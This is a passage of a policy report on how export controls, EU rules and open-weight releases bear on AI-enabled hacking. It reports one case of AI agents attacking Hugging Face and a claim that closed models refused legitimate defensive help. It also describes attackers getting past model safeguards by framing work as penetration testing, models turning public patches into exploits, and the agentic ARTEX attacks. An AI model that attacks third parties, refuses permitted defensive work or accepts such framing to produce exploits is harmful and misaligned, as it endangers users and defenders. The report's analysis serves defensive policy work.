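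The reach of export controls depends on what counts as an export as well as which models are covered. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that installing a covered model overseas would count as an export, but letting foreign customers use it through an app or website would not. If the Chinese company owned the overseas machines, it might get a licence automatically. Technology already in the public domain is exempt, and the ministry promised easier procedures, such as automatic licences, for exports involving open-source AI.

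Under these rules, Moonshot could continue selling foreigners access to a powerful hacking model but would need a licence to give them its weights. This fits the aim of keeping control of valuable technology better than the aim of stopping misuse. The ministry cited the danger of attacks on critical infrastructure, but Capacity's *China reportedly weighs up AI and chip export controls* (2026) describes earlier consultations, first reported by the Financial Times, about keeping Chinese technology and start-ups out of Western hands and limiting foreign downloads of model weights. The two aims overlap, though, because a hosted service can monitor its customers.

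#### Its status in December

The catalogue was still a proposal in early December. Comments closed on 15 November, and Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), dated 1 December, describes the final scope as undecided. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, also describes the catalogue as a proposal.

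Since 16 October, exporters have had to register transfers of any listed technology with the commerce ministry in advance, a requirement that lasts until the new catalogue takes effect. It covers sales and foreign licences, but it is less clear whether it covers posting weights online for anyone to download. ChinaTalk points out that the registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open releases.

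The draft had not stopped such releases by December. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, while the consultation was open, although the model's 2.8 trillion parameters put it well above the proposed limit. The exemption for public technology gives developers a reason to publish before the rules become final. But Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest flagship model after the draft appeared, so the prospect of a law may already have had some effect.

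### What each kind of law can reach

Governments can regulate hosted access, the publication of weights, chips, or the companies that host models and distribute files. The table lists the main limits of each approach.

| Target of the law | What it can stop | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a hosted model | New requests to that model, within hours | Use of downloaded models |
| Publication of weights | Future releases by developers under that government's authority | Releases from elsewhere, and use of earlier ones |
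| Chips | Some training of new models, and some large-scale hosting | Use of existing models on chips already sold |
| Hosting and downloads | Easy access through law-abiding companies | Private copies, and hosts in other countries |

Hosted access is the easiest to control, and Anthropic complied with the June order the day it arrived. A similar order about a published model would stop only the developer's own service.

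Chip controls work more slowly and mostly affect the next generation of models. The November US rule on data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies may delay Kimi K4, but it does not affect the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Chip controls have a limited effect on the use of published models, because most users can rent access and a state or well-funded group can buy the dozen or so accelerators that the largest models need.

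A government could also order cloud companies to stop offering a model and websites to delete its files. This would affect ordinary businesses, which mostly rent access to models. Z.ai, for example, sells its models through Amazon's cloud. But if only one country issued such an order, some customers would switch to hosts in another.

None of these laws can retrieve a copy that someone has already downloaded. Kimi K3.1 Pro takes about three and a half hours to download at one gigabit per second, and the owner can then run it on a machine disconnected from the internet. The developer isn't notified when this happens and has no list of owners, so a government wouldn't know who to order to delete the model. It could make possession a crime, but the hospitals, universities and security teams that it has least reason to fear would be the most likely to obey.

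#### The European Union's duties

The EU regulates the publication of weights but doesn't ban it. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of China's proposed threshold. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of the act's paperwork unless the model carries systemic risk. The duties apply to any developer, including Chinese ones, that puts such a model on the EU market. They began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later.

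The threshold covers the largest Chinese models, which used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, but it can miss efficient ones. DeepSeek-V3 used about a third of the threshold but outscored a Llama model that used nearly four times the threshold. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as risky, but it has to notice the model first.

For an open-weight model, most of these duties are useful only before release, when testing might lead a developer to filter its training data or hold back the weights. After release, the developer will hear of an incident only if someone reports it. The Commission can ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model. This would work much like the June order for a hosted service, but for published weights it would remove only the official download page.

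### The dispute over open weights

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues that most AI policy assumes governments can intervene through a small number of companies. A powerful model with public weights breaks that assumption. He expects such models to bring many benefits, including a boom in new businesses, along with harms that nobody can yet identify.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers targeted controls to a blanket ban. A targeted control might cover only the weights of models that can complete a specified attack in testing, which would leave the great majority of open-weight models unrestricted. But better scaffolds can raise a model's abilities after the test, so regulators would need a wide safety margin, which would make the control more like a ban.

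Opponents of restriction often appeal to competition with China. An open letter from July 2026, for example, is titled *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Publishing weights has cost Chinese developers revenue but won them trust and users around the world, as ChinaTalk notes. If American companies had to stop publishing theirs, foreign users who wanted to run a model themselves would probably choose a Chinese one.

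A purely American ban would also do little for security currently. In early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was well ahead of the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, so an attacker who lost access to Ergo could download Kimi instead. This argument would fail if an American developer published the strongest open-weight model, or if Chinese developers stopped publishing theirs.

The June order strengthened the argument from sovereignty, since a Japanese or Canadian company that relied on Fable 5 lost access to it in one evening through a decision its government had no say in. China's draft could make foreign users slightly less confident about future Chinese models, but not about the ones they already have.

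Researchers have a narrower claim to model weights, because some safety work depends on access to them. A law could exempt approved laboratories, which would preserve much of this work but exclude many independent researchers. The restriction would still fail if a single copy leaked.

The arguments on both sides match some companies' commercial interests. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed-weight models and would face less competition if the best open-weight ones disappeared. Chipmakers and cloud companies earn money when people run open-weight models, whoever trained them.

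The White House has reportedly decided to leave Chinese open-weight models out of its framework for testing frontier systems. The framework came from a June executive order that relies on voluntary cooperation, so the government could not have compelled Moonshot or Z.ai to take part. It can still test their models by other means, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3. But American developers that submit their models may have to wait for results while their Chinese competitors release models when they choose. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a review of up to 30 days before release, which Clark describes as close to an industry consensus. Thirty days is about a third of the 93-day lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro that Raschka measured in December.

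A restriction on publishing would therefore have to cover at least the United States and China to make much difference, and Mistral's release of Large 4 shows that Europe matters too. KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* reports that the American and Chinese governments were setting up a system to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Such a system is much easier to agree on than limits on what each country's companies may publish.

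## Does the delay give defenders enough time?

A delay of several months can be long enough to patch software that updates itself, but not equipment that waits a year for maintenance. It doesn't help an organisation whose stolen passwords still work. Several attacks in the autumn of 2026 needed little more than a cheap model and this kind of carelessness.

### The race as a sum

When a developer gives a new model to selected defenders, they have to find the flaws that it can find, fix them and get the fixes onto users' machines. Attackers have to wait for an open-weight model of similar ability and then put it to use. Defenders come out ahead if

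finding + fixing + installing < capability lag + adoption

AISI puts the lag in cyber offence at 4 to 7 months. Two cases suggest that adoption takes about a month. The open-weight GLM-5.3 was due to be available for download at the end of August. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* describes a hacker using it in attacks that ran from late September to early October. The same hacker used ARTEX, a free penetration-testing scaffold that appeared in July. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* covers an FBI warning that criminals were using it by August.

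Adoption will probably get faster, because ARTEX works with many models, so an attacker who already has it only needs to connect a new one. If adoption takes a month, attackers need 5 to 8 months in total, or about 150 to 240 days.

### A browser and a hospital scanner

Firefox downloads updates in the background and installs them when the user restarts the browser. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that the company began searching Firefox's code with frontier models in February 2026. In April, Mozilla shipped fixes for the 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Sixty days is therefore a generous allowance for finding and fixing flaws.

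Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, studied 18 Firefox fixes and found a median of 19 days between the corrected code becoming public and users being able to install it. They give no installation time for Firefox, but they report that Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's automatic update service, typically takes 7 days to offer a patch to 90% of a company's devices, and that it forces a restart on day 11.

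Industrial control systems and medical devices take longer to patch. Xiao and colleagues explain that these often have fixed maintenance windows, firmware that only the manufacturer can change, or guarantees of continuous service. They give no figures, so suppose that a hospital updates its scanner once a year. Suppose also that defenders take 30 days to find a flaw and the manufacturer fixes it in 90 days, the deadline Anthropic has been giving software maintainers.

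| | Firefox | Hospital scanner (assumed figures) |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and fixing | 60 days | 120 days |
| Releasing the fix | 19 days | Part of the 120 days |
| Installing it | 11 days | 0 to 365 days |
| Defenders' total | 90 days | 120 to 485 days, average about 300 |
| Attackers' total | 150 to 240 days | 150 to 240 days |

The delay gives Firefox's defenders enough time, with two to five months to spare. Finding and fixing vulnerabilities takes up two thirds of their time, so a better model or more engineers would help them most.

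For the scanner, the result depends on when hospitals install the fix. If their yearly updates fall evenly across the year, 8% of scanners have the fix after 150 days and 33% after 240. Even if the manufacturer had the fix ready on the first day, between 34% and 59% of scanners would still lack it when attackers were ready. Each extra month of delay protects about another 8% of scanners. Protecting all of them would take a delay of roughly 15 months, more than twice AISI's longest estimate.

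Many ordinary programs fall between these two. Desktop apps such as Discord and Slack contain their own copy of Chrome's code, which can be weeks or months out of date. In the spring of 2026, *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit*, by the security company Hacktron, reported that Discord's copy was nine major versions behind. Hacktron used Claude Opus to write a working exploit for that copy. This cost $2,283 and took about 20 hours of human help. A real attacker would also have needed a flaw in Discord's website to deliver the exploit.

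### How a fix reveals the flaw

The calculation so far assumes that attackers have to find each flaw themselves, but once a fix is public, they can compare the program before and after the change. If the new version checks the length of a piece of text, the old version presumably accepted text of any length. The attacker sends overlong text to both versions, and if only the old one crashes, the attacker has found the flaw and can start turning the crash into an exploit. For software whose source code is secret, such as Windows, the attacker compares the compiled files instead.

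Software makers try to limit what a fix reveals. Mozilla normally keeps its detailed bug reports private for several months to protect people who are slow to update (Mozilla, *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, 2026), but anyone can read the changed code.

Working backwards from a fix used to require rare skills and a lot of time. WannaCry, a worm that spread through Windows computers in 2017, struck 59 days after Microsoft published the relevant patch. Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic measured how much faster a model could do it. They gave Mythos Preview 18 fixes to the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. It used 14 of the flaws to crash the unpatched version and wrote working exploits for eight in about 12 hours, the first in just under an hour. The public Opus 4.8, with its safeguards off, wrote working exploits for two.

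Mythos Preview was tested on 21 Windows flaws without source code and wrote eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at a cost of about $2,000 each. It also crashed Windows through 13 of the 14 flaws that Microsoft had rated less likely or unlikely to be exploited. These results cover only part of an attack. The Windows exploits work only for someone who can already run programs on the machine, and an attacker using the Firefox exploits would still have to escape the browser's sandbox.

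By the autumn, an open-weight model could complete the Firefox attack. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 the public code changes that followed each of six Firefox releases between 17 September and 26 October. According to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), the model built an exploit for every release in 12 to 48 hours, at a cost of about $1,000. Each exploit could read a file on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious web page. The same approach failed against Chrome after Epoch spent about $100,000.

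GLM-5.3 used an unpublished flaw to escape Firefox's sandbox. Mozilla fixed the flaw on 27 October, after Epoch reported it. Mozilla had been searching for flaws with Mythos Preview since the spring, so either this one was new or the search had missed it. A delay does not protect users from flaws that defenders never find.

Defenders therefore have to meet another condition for every fix they publish:

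releasing + installing < time to turn the fix into an exploit

With the figures above, the left side is about 30 days for Firefox, and GLM-5.3 has cut the right side to at most two days. Withholding a model helps while attackers have nothing comparable, because they still need experts to study each fix. Once they have such a model, every new fix puts users who update slowly at risk. Defenders can best use a head start of a few months by fixing old flaws and speeding up updates.

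Attackers were already quick to exploit a flaw once someone else had done the difficult part and published a working demonstration. CrowdStrike (2026) found that 88% of the exploitation of such flaws that it observed in the first half of 2026 came within 48 hours of publication. Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Threat Actors Weaponize New Vulnerabilities in Under a Day* reports that the company's researchers say this pattern began before frontier AI was used in vulnerability research. The 88% figure counts only flaws that attackers exploited, so it is not the share of all published flaws that come under attack.

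### The attacks with a DeepSeek model

Vapor Panda, CrowdStrike's name for an espionage group linked to China, carried out the attacks in 14 countries that the company reported in October. In the 11 days from 17 October, the group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations, mostly with a DeepSeek model, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). The targets included foreign ministries, American defence companies and telecoms providers.

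CrowdStrike confirmed that the group was active inside nine of the organisations. It also told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 had probably suffered a break-in, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike*. That figure includes cases where the company has only moderate confidence.

AI's role is unusually clear because CrowdStrike recovered transcripts. A main agent passed work to planners and workers, which shared a record of what they had learned. A person set the goals and stepped in at decision points with instructions in Chinese. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said a human hacker typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500.

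The techniques were familiar. The operator gave the agents a file taken from a Greek government body's mail server in 2022. The keys in the file apparently still worked, and the agents used them to read mailboxes. The organisation had had four years to change those keys, so a longer delay before better open-weight models became available would not have protected it.

It is less clear that the group needed an open-weight model. Accounts of the attack do not establish whether it ran DeepSeek's model on its own machines or used a hosted service. The group also used a second, commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* notes that ARTEX appears able to connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

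The FBI found that DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common choice on attackers' copies of ARTEX. It gave three reasons: the models are capable enough, they are cheap, and they show no visible safeguards when the user describes the work as penetration testing. A closed-weight model with the same price and the same lax safeguards would presumably have served just as well, but its developer could later tighten those safeguards for every user, which DeepSeek cannot do.

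Other attackers have misused closed-weight models. The hacker who attacked the South Korean companies ran ARTEX mainly on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, used GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 for other work, and asked Claude for help finding places to sell the stolen data. Amazon found that thieves had stolen access keys for AI services and used them to run models that searched for more keys, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*.

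These attackers began before any open-weight model matched Mythos Preview. In August, the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 said it had not recorded any attacks using Kimi K3, which it believed was too expensive for hackers to run. The Straits Times' *China’s hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say* reports that the hackers preferred DeepSeek's weaker but cheaper models. The capability lag is therefore a poor guide to when AI attacks will begin, because many attacks need far less than frontier capability.

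A good scaffold may have mattered as much as the model. CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October, before the month was over. ARTEX's developer withdrew the code on 8 October because it was being abused, but copies still circulate.

### Black October

"Black October" is a popular name for a run of disclosures and break-ins, most of which became public within a few days of 21 October. How much AI had to do with them varies:

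| Incident | Was AI involved? |
|---|---|
| Two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web | Yes, defenders used it to find them |
| A flaw in GitLab, a tool for software developers, with the highest severity rating | Probably, in finding it |
| A flaw in Java, rated 9.1 out of 10 | Probably, in finding it |
| Weak security keys from the Indian company eMudhra | Possibly, in finding them |
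| Break-ins at the AI gateway LiteLLM and the hosting platform Railway | Not established |

The judgements on GitLab, Java and eMudhra come from Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?*. The evidence on PHP is firmer. Sundararajan explains in *Black October* that two security teams found the flaws independently. Calif used OpenAI's frontier models through the Patch the Planet programme, and Google's Wiz used in-house models. People had suspected since 2004 that such an attack might be possible, but nobody had made it work.

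The repair went badly. The PHP Foundation gave 18 hours' notice of its patch so website owners could prepare. Within hours, someone accidentally released a video of the attack, which was enough for others to work out the flaw with AI's help. A security company then published its own version of the fix six hours early. Governments advised owners to take affected systems offline, and several European government sites became unavailable. The official patch did not cover older versions of PHP, and volunteers did much of the repair work.

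It is still uncertain how much damage attackers did. Cloudflare, which protects websites, saw attempted attacks rise from thousands to millions. A day after the announcement, the security firm Hunt.io said the criminals it tracked seemed to have no working tool. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, had heard of some successful break-ins but called the evidence anecdotal. Both accounts come from The Straits Times' *AI-discovered bugs may soon trigger fresh disruptions, cyber experts say*. Site owners imposed many of the outages themselves as a precaution.

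Black October is therefore weak evidence about the danger of open-weight models. The clearest case of AI finding flaws came from defenders, at least one of whom used closed-weight models, and the published accounts do not identify the models that attackers used against PHP. Black October is better evidence about the work of defenders, for whom finding flaws has become much quicker than releasing and installing fixes. The Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* also points out that a rise in disclosures does not mean an equal rise in successful attacks.

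### Buy time, or adapt faster?

AISI argues that delay gives defenders "preparation time". Firefox is the best example. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, compared with 31 a year earlier, according to Buntz (2026), in *Who has access to Claude Mythos-tier models (and beyond) will redefine cybersecurity*. PHP is a less reassuring example. By some estimates, 70% of websites use it, yet its two critical flaws remained until more than six months after Anthropic gave its partners Mythos Preview. By then GLM-5.3's weights had been due for almost two months. As far as anyone knows, defenders still found the flaws first, but their lead was not reliable enough to plan around.

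Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, argued in 2025 that stopping dangerous capabilities from spreading is the wrong goal. She called the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability the "adaptation buffer", and wanted governments to use that time to make society harder to harm. AISI and Toner agree that the period is temporary. The practical disagreement is whether to put more effort into lengthening it or using it.

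For equipment that is updated slowly, using the delay to update more often helps more than extending it, by this calculation. Suppose the hospital updates its scanner every three months instead of once a year. The share of scanners with the fix when attackers are ready rises from 8% to 33% if attackers need 150 days, and from 33% to 100% if they need 240. A month's extra delay would add 8 percentage points in the first case. However, more frequent updates require money and downtime, and many hospitals cannot make them without the manufacturer.

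Some defenders have already begun to adapt. Mozilla now releases small Firefox updates roughly weekly instead of monthly, and Microsoft can install some Windows patches without a restart. Epoch AI advises developers to shorten the gap between publishing a fix and delivering it, and to avoid fixing several flaws at once if an attacker could combine them. Rewriting important code in languages such as Rust, which prevent many memory errors, removes whole classes of flaws but takes years. Simpler measures would have helped against Vapor Panda. CrowdStrike recommends replacing keys after any suspected leak, including keys in old backups, according to The National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*.

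Adaptation also has limits. Jason Clinton, a security executive at Anthropic, warned in October that there would not be enough time to patch critical infrastructure, according to UNN's *Cybersecurity experts sound the alarm over a new era of AI-powered hacking*. A hospital that cannot update a device can keep it off the internet, but an attacker who gets into the hospital's network another way may still reach it.

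### Do open models help defenders more?

Supporters of open-weight models point to the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. *When Guardrails Go Wrong* claims that safeguards stopped closed-weight models from helping with the defence, which suggests that the problem was refusals rather than a lack of approval. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 in its defence. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls that overstated.

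Mozilla makes a more general argument for optimism. Attackers have long been able to spend months looking for a single flaw, while defenders had to protect all of their code. If models make all flaws easy to find, defenders can find them too, and the attackers' advantage shrinks. This is plausible for a browser with a large security team and automatic updates. It is much less plausible for a hospital scanner. An open-weight model can help the manufacturer write a fix, but the hospital still has to install it, and attackers need only one unpatched machine.

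The opposite position is that developers should never publish the weights of some models. Cybernews quotes Guillaume Princen, a senior Anthropic executive, as saying that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". A forum post, *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, argues that nearly all the defences proposed by Anthropic's chief executive assume that attackers do not have the weights. The scanner example supports this position, since no likely delay is long enough to protect all such equipment. However, refusing to publish one new model would not have stopped Vapor Panda, which was effective enough using a cheap model and old keys.

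#### Lambert's reconsideration

Nathan Lambert, who has defended open-weight models for years, has become more cautious. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published by Interconnects in April, he welcomed a delay of 6 to 18 months between closed-weight and open-weight models as a good balance. He also accepted that hacking might be a "red line" beyond which publishing weights becomes morally grey. He guessed that running a model like Mythos would take about 100 data-centre chips and $10,000 a day, and expected that cost to keep most attackers away.

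By the autumn, Lambert thought the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos's weights had leaked in April. When he reconsidered this view on 30 October, he admitted that he should have defined "fine". He now expects an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software, but still distinguishes that from a disaster in which public infrastructure fails.

TeamT5's comments about Kimi K3 support Lambert's view that running costs hold attackers back, but many criminals can afford $1,000 for a Firefox exploit.

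The bigger problem with Lambert's claim about an April release is that it rests on how little visible damage followed the release of GLM-5.3, by which time defenders had been using Mythos Preview for more than four months. If Mythos Preview's weights had become public in April, attackers could have started looking for Firefox's 271 flaws before most users had the fixes. We would expect little visible damage in September whether Lambert is right or the delay worked.
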